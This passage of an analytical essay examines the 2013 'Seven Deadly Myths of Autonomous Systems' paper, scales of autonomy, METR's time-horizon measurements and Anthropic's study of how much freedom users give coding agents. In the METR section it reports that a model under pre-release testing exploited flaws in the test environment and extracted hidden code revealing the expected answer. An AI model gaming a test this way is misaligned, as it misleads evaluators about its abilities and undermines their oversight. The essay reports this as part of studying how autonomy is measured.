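# The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems

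## The 2013 essay, what prompted it and what it claims

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* is an eight-page essay that Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues published in the May/June 2013 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine on artificial intelligence. It concerns machines that engineers and officials call autonomous, such as drones, planetary rovers, underwater vehicles and software agents, which do part of their work without moment-to-moment human control. The authors identified seven beliefs about these machines that they considered widespread and false. They argued that developers who act on these beliefs predictably produce equipment that frustrates its users and has unintended consequences.

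Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and David Woods was a professor at Ohio State University. Bradshaw, Hoffman and Ken Ford edited the magazine department on human-centered computing in which the essay appeared. The essay is a brisk, polemical column that ends with a call for "sincere repentance and reformation".

The essay comes from cognitive systems engineering, a field that studies people and machines together as one system. Baxter's 2011 handbook entry, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, dates the field's full formulation to the early 1980s. Computers were then spreading through industrial control rooms, and poor deployment of the new technology was causing more failures, among which Baxter counts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The field's basic unit of analysis is the "joint cognitive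 system", which can be a person using a tool or two people working together, but not one person alone. A researcher in this tradition who studies an autopilot therefore asks how the pilot and the autopilot fly the aircraft together.

Woods founded the field with Erik Hollnagel. Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, pointed out that an operator works from a mental model of the machine and that the machine's design contains an image of the operator. They made it the designer's job to match that image to real users and how they think. In 2013, Woods and his co-authors applied the same outlook to drones and rovers.

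### The Defense Science Board report

The authors named a US Department of Defense (DoD) report, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), as their "immediate catalyst". The board is a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, and one of its task forces delivered the report in July 2012. The department's head of acquisition had ordered the study in March 2010. He largely took it for granted that the armed forces should have more autonomy, and asked for opportunities for "more aggressive application of autonomy" and for a roadmap to its battlefield potential "as rapidly and efficiently as possible".

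The task force agreed with the premise and concluded that the military was underusing autonomy, including already proven capabilities: automated takeoff and landing, navigation between set waypoints, path planning, and automatic return to base after a lost radio link. It estimated that automating takeoff and landing could reduce 30% of the Predator drone's operating costs. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, headlined its summary *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, which is a fair reading.

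The task force identified several obstacles. The services coordinated their research badly, and many of the designs were poor. The services had also rushed unmanned vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan, so operators often first learned to use them in combat. Planners had expected to keep 20 drone orbits going but then faced a demand for 85, around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The task force traced much of this extra staffing to brittle designs, which worked well in the expected conditions but broke down outside them. It thought designers had focused on the computer and neglected the collaboration between the computer and its operators. For the same reason, it advised the department to stop using levels of autonomy to guide development. It wrote that the true value of unmanned systems lay in extending what people can do rather than in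 "a direct human replacement".

The essay takes this report as its starting point and ends by commending it. Bradshaw and colleagues call continuing research on more capable machines essential, so the essay is not a case against automation. They treat under-reliance (allowing a machine less freedom than its ability warrants) as an error, along with over-trust (allowing it more). Their complaint is that developers put too much effort into making machines independent of people and too little into making them good to work with.

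The two documents differ in emphasis on staffing, though. The task force thought that properly designed autonomy would let one person operate several vehicles, and it expected savings in manpower to matter as budgets tightened. The essay treats the wish to save on salaries with suspicion. It describes this wish as a main reason why engineers keep pursuing full autonomy (operation with no human help or supervision), and warns that more autonomy calls for different human expertise and "not always fewer humans". The two positions are compatible, because the task force made its savings conditional on good design, but the essay gives little sense of how much the Board hoped to economize on people.

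An appendix to the report lists Woods among the task force's ten members, under two co-chairs, and the report's bibliography includes several papers by him and his co-authors. The essay mentions neither fact, though it quotes the report at length to support its arguments about Myths 2, 3 and 4. The report's agreement with the essay is therefore weaker corroboration than it appears. It still has some value as evidence, because the other members included three retired generals and admirals and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, none of whom had an obvious stake in Woods's academic program.

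### Automation, autonomy and the work system

Four terms recur throughout the debate. One is automation, which the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, defines as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. An elevator that stops at the right floor without an attendant is a simple example.

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for self-governance, but people use it to mean different things. One is self-sufficiency, or how far a machine can do a given task in a given setting without help. Another is self-directedness, or how far the machine is free from outside control, whatever its ability. The Defense Science Board's working definition counts any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomy. That is close to the definition of automation, and the essay switches freely between the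 two words. It applies findings about older automation to machines it calls autonomous, so a sceptic may ask whether the findings carry over.

A work system is the combination of people, machines, tasks and setting that gets a job done. The term is standard in ergonomics. The international standard ISO 6385, as quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Work System* entry, describes workers and equipment "acting together" in a workspace and environment, under conditions that the tasks impose. For a military drone, the work system includes the aircraft, its pilot and sensor operator, the analysts who watch the video, the maintenance crew, the mission and the weather.

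Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Its classic tool is a list of 11 statements about what humans do better and what machines do better, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up in 1951 while writing about air traffic control. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Much of the essay is an argument against dividing work this way.

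### The seven myths

The title alludes to the seven deadly sins, which are grave in themselves and also lead to other sins. Bradshaw and colleagues think that believing one myth similarly leads to believing others. Someone who regards autonomy as a component, for instance, tends to forget that a machine's competence depends on its setting. A sponsor who expects full autonomy to remove the need for people will soon believe that a struggling program only needs more autonomy. The list below gives the myths in their original order, each with the authors' main reply.

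1. "Autonomy" is unidimensional, a single thing that everyone understands. The authors answer that the word covers at least self-sufficiency and self-directedness, and that designers have to keep the two in balance.
2. "Levels of autonomy", an ordered scale from full human control to full machine control, provide a useful scientific grounding for development roadmaps. The authors deny that any single scale of this kind can measure autonomy or tell a designer what to build.
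3. Autonomy is a widget, a discrete component of a machine. They describe it instead as an idealized account of how the machine, the work and the situation interact.
4. Autonomous systems are autonomous. Strictly speaking none is, they reply, because no machine (and no person) can perform competently in every task and situation.
5. Full autonomy, once achieved, obviates the need for people and machines to collaborate. The authors point out that nearly all of the most challenging deployments so far have had human experts in crucial roles, and they do not put this down only to the current limits of the machines.
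6. As machines acquire more autonomy, they will work as simple substitutes for human capability, or as multipliers of it. Help of any kind, the authors answer, changes the nature of the task and the skills that it requires.
7. "Full autonomy" is not only possible but always desirable. They call it "barely possible" in the usual simplistic sense of the phrase, and they list reasons why more automation can make matters worse.

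These replies need different kinds of support. Myths 1, 3 and 4 concern concepts. A machine that has much of one property called autonomy and little of another is enough to show that autonomy is more than one quantity. No system is autonomous without qualification, because competence is always competence at some task in some setting. Performance records have little bearing on such claims, since even a drone that never crashed would be good at flying and incapable of many other tasks. The claims are therefore secure, but they do not rule out much. An engineer can accept all of them and still build a vehicle that needs no driver on a specified set of roads.

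Myth 2 concerns method. A scale that describes autonomy crudely can still help someone plan a research program or write a specification, so the relevant evidence is the experience of people who have tried to use one for this. The authors rely heavily on the Defense Science Board, whose task force had watched the military services, and even groups within one service, spend significant time and money on defining autonomy.

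The argument becomes empirical with Myths 5 and 6. Both beliefs, and the essay's rejection of them, imply predictions about staffing, workload and performance when a machine takes on more of a job. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) later restated the beliefs as claims that one could check against personnel and accident records, namely that automation reduces the need for manpower, requires less training for operators, and reduces errors. New machines can change whether these claims are true. The 2013 argument also includes a forecast as a premise, which, unlike the definition of a word, can go out of date: for the foreseeable future, even the brightest machine agents would be limited in the generality of their reasoning, adaptability and social abilities.

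Myth 7 combines a factual claim, that full autonomy is possible, with a value judgment, that it is always desirable. Two people might agree about every benefit and drawback of removing the human from a task and still disagree about whether to do it. Because of the word "always", a single bad case refutes the belief, and the authors name nobody who holds it in that form. How often full autonomy is worth having is a harder question. The authors grant that one can argue effectively for minimizing human involvement in some industrial manufacturing jobs.

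The essay reports no experiment of its own. It draws on earlier studies and on examples, including a thermostat, a Navy SEAL, NASA's Mars rovers and a writer who exchanges a pencil for a computer. Its densest evidence is a table comparing eight supposed benefits of automation with what happened in practice. The table comes from a 1997 handbook chapter that Woods wrote with Nadine Sarter and Charles Billings, and it gives general patterns without numbers. More than half of the 22 works cited have at least one of the essay's four authors' names on them. These limitations matter little for the conceptual claims, which a reader can check by thinking them through, but they matter a good deal for Myths 5 and 6. Examples and summaries can show that automation sometimes adds work or creates new errors, but not how often it does so or whether the losses outweigh the gains.

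Two companion papers followed in the same magazine in 2014. In *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) examined two incidents of the 2003 Iraq war in which US Patriot missile units shot down friendly aircraft, and traced them to earlier decisions about design, training and staffing. The other paper proposed principles for designing machines that work well with people, a constructive task the essay had left for a future column.

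## Self-sufficiency and self-directedness: why autonomy is not one quantity

Bradshaw and colleagues reject Myth 1 because a system can be self-sufficient without being self-directed, and vice versa. They take both senses of autonomy from ordinary usage. French speakers describe a person who is capable of living independently as *autonome*, meaning self-sufficient. A political district is called an autonomous region if it is free from outside control, which makes it self-directed.

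A system can have either property without the other. A drone that loses its radio link is free of outside control, but it may still be unable to fly home. An autopilot may be able to land an airliner in fog, but it does nothing when the pilot chooses to fly by hand.

Ability and freedom probably go together, since people mostly give a free hand to machines that work. A single autonomy score could therefore be a rough guide, much as small, medium and large work as clothes sizes because tall people tend to be heavier. But it would hide the cases a designer most needs to find, where ability and freedom don't match. An incompetent machine with a free hand would get the same middling score as a competent one that has to wait for permission.

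"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" is less convincing when it sorts the earlier literature into its two senses of autonomy. Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor had measured autonomy as an agent's independence from its physical environment or social group, which the paper counts as self-directedness. Michael Luck and colleagues had argued that generating its own goals makes an agent autonomous, which the paper counts as self-sufficiency. The second classification seems wrong, because a machine that sets its own goals may be bad at achieving them. Goal-setting is closer to self-directedness, and it may be a third property, since a machine can be free of outside control while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it.

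### The chart and the Mars rovers

The essay's first figure is a chart with self-sufficiency increasing from left to right and self-directedness increasing from bottom to top. Each corner is labeled with a problem. At the bottom left, a machine that can do little and is allowed to do little is a burden to its operators. The problem is over-trust at the top left, where the machine has more freedom than ability, and under-reliance at the bottom right, where it has more ability than freedom. The top right, where most engineers would hope to end up, is labeled "not well understood". A machine there is both capable and free, but the people around it may be unable to tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Woods calls this "strong silent automation".

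"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" gives the early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. NASA did not fully trust the rovers to act autonomously, and failure would have been very expensive, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. The paper's definition of under-reliance requires a machine that is competent enough, but the paper gives no evidence about how well the rovers would have driven if left alone. Nobody can pull a rover out of a sand trap on Mars. If the engineers had no good way of knowing whether the software would avoid one, close control was reasonable, even if the software would have coped.

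NASA has since loosened its control a great deal. Vandi Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, reported that the rover's own software evaluated the terrain for 88% of the 17.7 kilometers that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. Opportunity, which landed in 2004, drove only 2.4 kilometers this way in 14 years. People on Earth still decide where Perseverance should go and what it should study. Perseverance is also better at driving, as it has a dedicated computer for processing images and can plan its path while moving. Because its ability rose along with its freedom, its record does not show that NASA was wrong to keep the earlier rovers under close control.

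### One coding agent in all four corners

Changing only a machine's task and permissions can move it to any corner of the chart. Consider an AI programming agent, a language model that plans its work and uses software tools to write and run code. An easy task for it is to rename a function throughout a program that has thorough tests. A hard one is to design a new test of AI ability that professional evaluators would want to use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave models the hard task, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

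| Task | Permissions | Corner of the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new AI evaluation | A person approves every step | Burden: the person corrects every draft and ends up doing the design |
| Design a new AI evaluation | The agent runs the test and publishes the results | Over-trust: a bad test goes into use |
| Rename a function | A person approves every edit | Under-reliance: the person clicks "yes" 300 times |
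| Rename a function | The agent edits and merges the code alone | Not well understood: the code is right, but colleagues find hundreds of changed files and no explanation |

In the last row, a clear summary from the agent would solve the problem without any change to its ability or its permissions.

Both axes depend on the task, so a product has no fixed point on the chart. A buyer who asks how autonomous a coding agent is needs to specify the task and the agent's permissions. It is still possible to average an agent's ability over a stated list of tasks, as METR does, but the average holds only for tasks like those on the list.

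### The diagonal

*The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* advises designers to move up the chart's 45-degree diagonal, increasing what a machine can do and keeping its freedom in balance with its ability. If a designer follows this advice perfectly, a single number can record the machine's progress along the diagonal, so the paper seems to bring back the single scale it rejected.

I do not think "The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" contradicts itself, because it can recommend one path without claiming that no other positions are possible. Similarly, a doctor can recommend a weight for each height without supposing that height and weight are the same thing.

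A bigger difficulty is that the chart's axes have no units. Its 45-degree line makes sense only if a given amount of freedom can match a given amount of ability, and "The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" offers no way to compare the two. The right match also depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose an agent's action goes wrong with probability *q*, a mistake costs *L*, and a person who checks the action beforehand catches a fraction *r* of mistakes. Checking then saves *r* × *q* × *L* per action on average, and it is worth doing when that exceeds the cost of the check. If *q* is 1% and *r* is 80%, a check saves 8 cents where a mistake costs $10, and $800 where a mistake costs $100,000. If each check costs a dollar, the agent should act unchecked in the first case but not in the second, though its ability is the same in both. The paper notes that people restrict machines when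 errors could be disastrous, but neither axis shows the cost of an error.

### Whether two dimensions are enough

Bradshaw and colleagues claim only that autonomy has "at least" two dimensions, and other writers have chosen different ones. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, listed three: the command relationship between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision handed over to it. He illustrated the need for the third with toasters and land mines, which are both very simple and work without human involvement once someone has activated them, but pose radically different risks.

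Scharre's command relationship is close to self-directedness, but his dimension of complexity is different from self-sufficiency. An old mechanical thermostat is very simple, yet it does its job well on its own. None of his three dimensions measures how well a machine does its task, which the essay's chart includes. Scharre considers competence only when he recommends "operationally-relevant autonomy", meaning enough to get the job done. His account does cover the stakes, which the chart leaves out.

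The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed another two-axis chart in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with human control on one axis and computer automation on the other. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because no driver could react in time, and a bicycle is the reverse. Shneiderman mainly argued that a good design can be high on both, as with a digital camera that sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses and frames the picture.

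The camera fits the essay's chart if each of its functions is plotted separately. Plotted as a whole, it would fall in the under-reliance corner, because it is a capable machine under close human control, yet nobody is under-using it. The camera has both the ability and the freedom to set the exposure, but neither to choose a subject. Scharre likewise thought it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the function.

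Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. Their "autonomy" is roughly self-directedness, and what the essay calls self-sufficiency is spread over the other three. Splitting it up is useful because two systems can be ranked by self-sufficiency only on a particular task. For example, a program that plays Go better than any human pursues a hard goal in one narrow domain, while a chatbot can do a little of almost everything.

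Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, come closest to the essay's distinction, although they do not cite the essay. They work at ExxonMobil and wanted a procedure for approving AI agents across a large company. They rate what an agent can technically do from C1 to C5, and what the company permits it to do from A1 to A5. The capability rating caps the permission rating, and a risk review then determines how far below that cap the agent should stay.

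One of the company's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes the work to specialized agents, which detect the gap, read the job logs to find its cause and start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialized agent C3 but the combined system C4, because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates them. The company nevertheless runs the system at A3, where a person monitors results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. A repair job without oversight can corrupt data further down the pipeline or introduce errors that nobody notices. The company could have chosen a lower level, where the system only recommends repairs, but it thought A3 acceptable because people can check the output against the true data and undo the repairs.

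A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It has a C3 rating, but the company allows it only to give advice. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well, and there is often no independent data to check the answer against.

Zheng and colleagues describe the gap between capability and permission as a governance choice, not a deficiency. That is only partly right for the data system. Its designers limited each agent's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because language models are less reliable over longer chains, so some of the caution reflects the limits of the technology. The paper also contains no error rates or comparison with the same system running at A4. It is evidence that a large company finds the distinction useful, but not that the company chose the right level.

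The ceiling causes a further problem because the capability ratings describe an agent's general ability rather than its ability at a particular task. A thermostat would get the lowest rating, C1, which allows it to act only when a person calls on it, yet it can safely run a heating system for months. Zheng and colleagues say elsewhere that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with the ceiling.

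Distinguishing self-sufficiency from self-directedness is enough to refute Myth 1, but deciding how much freedom a machine should have also requires estimating how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone would notice it in time.

### Measuring ability: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure what AI agents can do alone. It is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, with new tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every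 3.6 months.

The standard method starts with a set of mostly software tasks and an estimate of how long each takes a person. The model attempts them all, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). For a model with an eight-hour horizon, that is two hours if *b* is 1, but only half an hour if *b* is 0.5. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ a good deal in how far one would trust them alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why there is no 99% figure: it would take many more tasks, most of them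 very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

In terms of the essay's chart, METR's test measures self-sufficiency while holding self-directedness fixed at a high value, since nobody helps or interrupts the model. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that estimates from its suite of about 230 tasks often had a margin of error of a factor of two in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

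The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Another problem is that most of the human times for the newer tasks are estimates, as Faisal noted.

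Cheating also complicates the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Such a model is very capable, but it does not always apply its ability to the task people intended.

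A single time horizon also doesn't cover every kind of work. In November, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of task too. Faisal reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier.

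### Measuring freedom: Anthropic's usage study

Measuring self-directedness requires looking at what people let an agent do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the records because privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting them.

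The company timed each Claude Code turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the user base doubled.

By default, a user has to approve each action that Claude Code takes. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic explains that beginners vet each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may set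 harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it.

Under any of these explanations, the figures are evidence against treating self-directedness as one quantity. Experienced users gave the agent more freedom from control before it acted and less while it was acting. The essay's vertical axis combines the two, so its argument against a single measure of autonomy also applies to one of its own dimensions.

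### Whether the "deployment overhang" is under-reliance or prudence

Anthropic concluded that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "significant deployment overhang". If that is right, the under-reliance that the essay illustrated with Mars rovers is now common among programmers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people use it for more, so its evidence needs careful scrutiny.

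Part of that evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. This suggests that something besides ability was driving the growth, such as users' trust or product improvements. But a smooth rise does not show whether people gave the agent more or less freedom than it could handle. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A better model would produce both changes even if nobody had been too cautious before.

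Anthropic also compared its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that these numbers are not directly comparable, and the problem is serious, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while the Claude Code figure is the time the agent ran. An agent that finished a five-hour job in 42 minutes would show no overhang.

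Many of the pauses have little to do with mistrust. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval. Even with looser permissions, the agent would have lacked the user's preference between approaches. When users interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

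A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone, and real work is often messier than a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google. The horizons at 80% success that Naam estimated by extrapolating from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, since Naam derived the METR-style estimates from a different index of AI capability. But the models were newer and stronger than those in Anthropic's study, so the results suggest that some of the caution Anthropic recorded was justified.

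The stakes also matter. Anthropic had Claude score customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and found few groups of actions that were high on both. Routine checks of whether a system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. These scores are a model's rough judgments, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Still, it is prudent to supervise most closely where mistakes would do the most harm.

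Other figures suggest under-reliance. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. A person was involved in up to 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in at most 67% on the most complex ones. Some of that difference is practical, since nobody can approve every step of a very long job. But approving small edits has little benefit when tests would catch the errors and anyone could undo the changes, and the habits of experienced users suggest that many of them agree.

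The overhang is therefore probably real for new users doing routine, reversible programming, but unproven for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Anthropic's study recorded how often people intervened, but not what would have happened if they hadn't. A trial could settle the question by running similar tasks with and without step-by-step approval, then comparing the errors caught with the time lost.

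## Levels of autonomy as a scale and as a development plan

If ability and freedom vary separately, a single scale of autonomy cannot measure both. Bradshaw and colleagues still devote Myth 2 to such scales because they found the idea so pervasive. The myth holds both that an ordered scale can rank machines by their autonomy and that developers should plan their work as progress up that scale. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. For example, an accurate ranking of buildings by height is not a reason to build taller ones.

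### Sheridan's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. In the 1970s human divers were reaching the limits of depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied work on the seabed alone. Engineers therefore wanted a person at the surface to share the work with a computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of remotely controlled vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out ten ways of sharing it:

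1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
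7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

A system that a graduate student was developing at Sheridan's MIT laboratory illustrates the list, because one small job goes from manual control to automatic control and back. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator first guides a mechanical arm onto the nut. The computer then turns the nut, pulls, and measures the resistance. If the nut holds, the computer repeats the cycle, and if the nut comes free, it hands control back. The operator can take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

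The list measures more than one thing. Levels 2 to 6 differ in who chooses the action and who can stop it, while Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the person hears afterwards, which decreases as the level rises. A developer who treated the list as a series of goals would be working toward the "strong silent automation" that Woods complained about.

Sheridan did not intend the scale as a series of goals. In 2018 he explained that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). He gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

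### The Defense Science Board's objections and its replacement

By 2012 the Pentagon had paid for many studies that turned such levels into roadmaps. The Defense Science Board thought most of these studies relied on popularized versions of Sheridan's work, and gave two reasons for abandoning them.

One reason was that planners had misread the levels. Sheridan had offered them as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given time, but planners treated them as milestones. They assumed that a vehicle operates at a single level, that the levels are separate steps of increasing difficulty, and that autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer. The other reason was that research on real missions contradicts those assumptions. A mission consists of many functions, which change as it unfolds and often run at the same time. People and computers can divide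 each function differently. For example, a drone may hold its course automatically while a person aims the camera and software monitors the engine temperature.

The misreading is a weak argument by itself, since people often put tools to good uses that their inventors did not intend. The point about simultaneous functions is much stronger, because it rules out assigning one level to a whole vehicle for a whole mission, although a designer could still assign a level to each function at each moment.

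The Board also blamed the roadmaps for some of the brittle, heavily staffed equipment it had found. It said that programs that focused on the computer functions needed for the next level neglected less obvious functions and the displays that let operators confirm what a vehicle was doing. The Board presented this as its observation of the services, and did not compare programs that used levels with those that didn't.

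The Board's position was milder than the essay's. Its executive summary still describes autonomy as "a continuum", running from complete human control to extensive delegation under light supervision. The Board's members objected to discrete steps and to single labels for whole vehicles. Bradshaw and colleagues also doubt that a system can be described as having more or less autonomy, an idea the Board's members did not object to.

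Instead of levels, the Board proposed that designers examine every system from three views. The *cognitive echelon* view covers who makes which decisions: the operator of one vehicle, the leader who plans for a team of vehicles, and the commander who manages resources across an operation. The *mission timeline* view divides the job into phases, because automation can help differently with takeoff, cruising and landing.

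The *trade space* view covers five trade-offs. Software that finds the best answer in expected conditions may fail in unexpected ones. Software that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer fits. Spreading decisions across many units lets each act on its own situation, but the units then have to coordinate. A wide view of the battlefield helps people see how events connect, but it can overwhelm them with data. Short-term goals may conflict with long-term ones.

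For surveillance drones, the first two views form a grid of three echelons by three phases. A designer who fills it in might find plenty of automation for the operator during the cruise, but none to help the commander reassign 20 drones when a storm arrives. The Board thought this was typical because most effort had gone into controlling single vehicles during the routine part of a mission.

A grid like this reveals gaps well, but it doesn't help an official who has to say whether a program has advanced since last year, because it has no total score. The Board called it a "candidate" framework and a point of departure, and parts of it were unfinished. The executive summary calls the trade-off between centralized and distributed action "impact", while the technical chapter puts it under "perspectives".

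### The essay's seven further reasons

Bradshaw and colleagues add seven objections of their own, of uneven quality. The two best concern measurement. The first is that levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning, deciding and acting, as if they were equivalent. The second is that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", so it is not always clear which of two arrangements is higher. They barely argue for the second, but a small example proves it.

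Suppose an engineer scores machines from 0 to 10 on how much of the sensing they do and how much of the acting. System A is a car that detects every obstacle and lane marking but only nudges the brake, so it scores 10 for sensing and 2 for acting. System B is a tractor that steers itself precisely along a line that a surveyor has mapped and notices little else. It scores 2 for sensing and 10 for acting. If sensing has weight *w* and acting has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

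A: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*

B: 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 8*w*

A ranks higher if *w* is above one half, and B ranks higher if it is below. The properties of the car and the tractor don't determine *w*, so somebody has to choose it based on what the ranking is for.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because the numbers on a scale of levels express only an order. Suppose system A scores 10 for sensing and 2 for acting, while system C scores 5 and 6, so A beats C by 12 to 11. If the sensing scale is renumbered so that its top step is 8 instead of 10, every system keeps its place in the order for sensing, but C now beats A by 11 to 10.

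Some pairs of machines can be ranked without weighting their functions. If one machine does at least as much as another on every function, and more on some, it is more automated. This often happens within a product line, where each new version keeps the old features and adds a few, and it may explain why levels of autonomy seem so natural to engineers.

Other objections concern what a level leaves out. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that autonomy is relative to a task and its context, but a user can fix this by stating the task next to the level. They also claim that levels encourage people to see simultaneous activities as sequential. To support this psychological claim, they cite an earlier column in the same magazine about the human tendency to oversimplify, but they give no example of a planner who made this mistake because of a scale.

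The third and most serious omission is teamwork. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper on driving, distinguishes a "who does what" perspective on automation from a "how to work together" perspective, and places levels in the first. Two cars that divided steering and braking between driver and computer in the same way would have the same level, even if only one showed the driver what it had detected. That car would be much easier to drive safely.

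The last two objections are mostly assertion. Bradshaw and colleagues say levels are not "human-centered" because designers who use them still have to be told separately to make technology usable and understandable. Hardly any measurement is human-centered by that standard. The authors had just quoted a survey of research on human-robot interaction that called levels perhaps the "most strongly human-centered application" of the concept of autonomy, and they never say why the survey was wrong. They also complain that levels do not help engineers turn findings about users into software. That is a good argument against using levels as a development plan, but not against using them as a scale, because a scale could describe a machine accurately without explaining how to build it.

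### A level that changes during one trip

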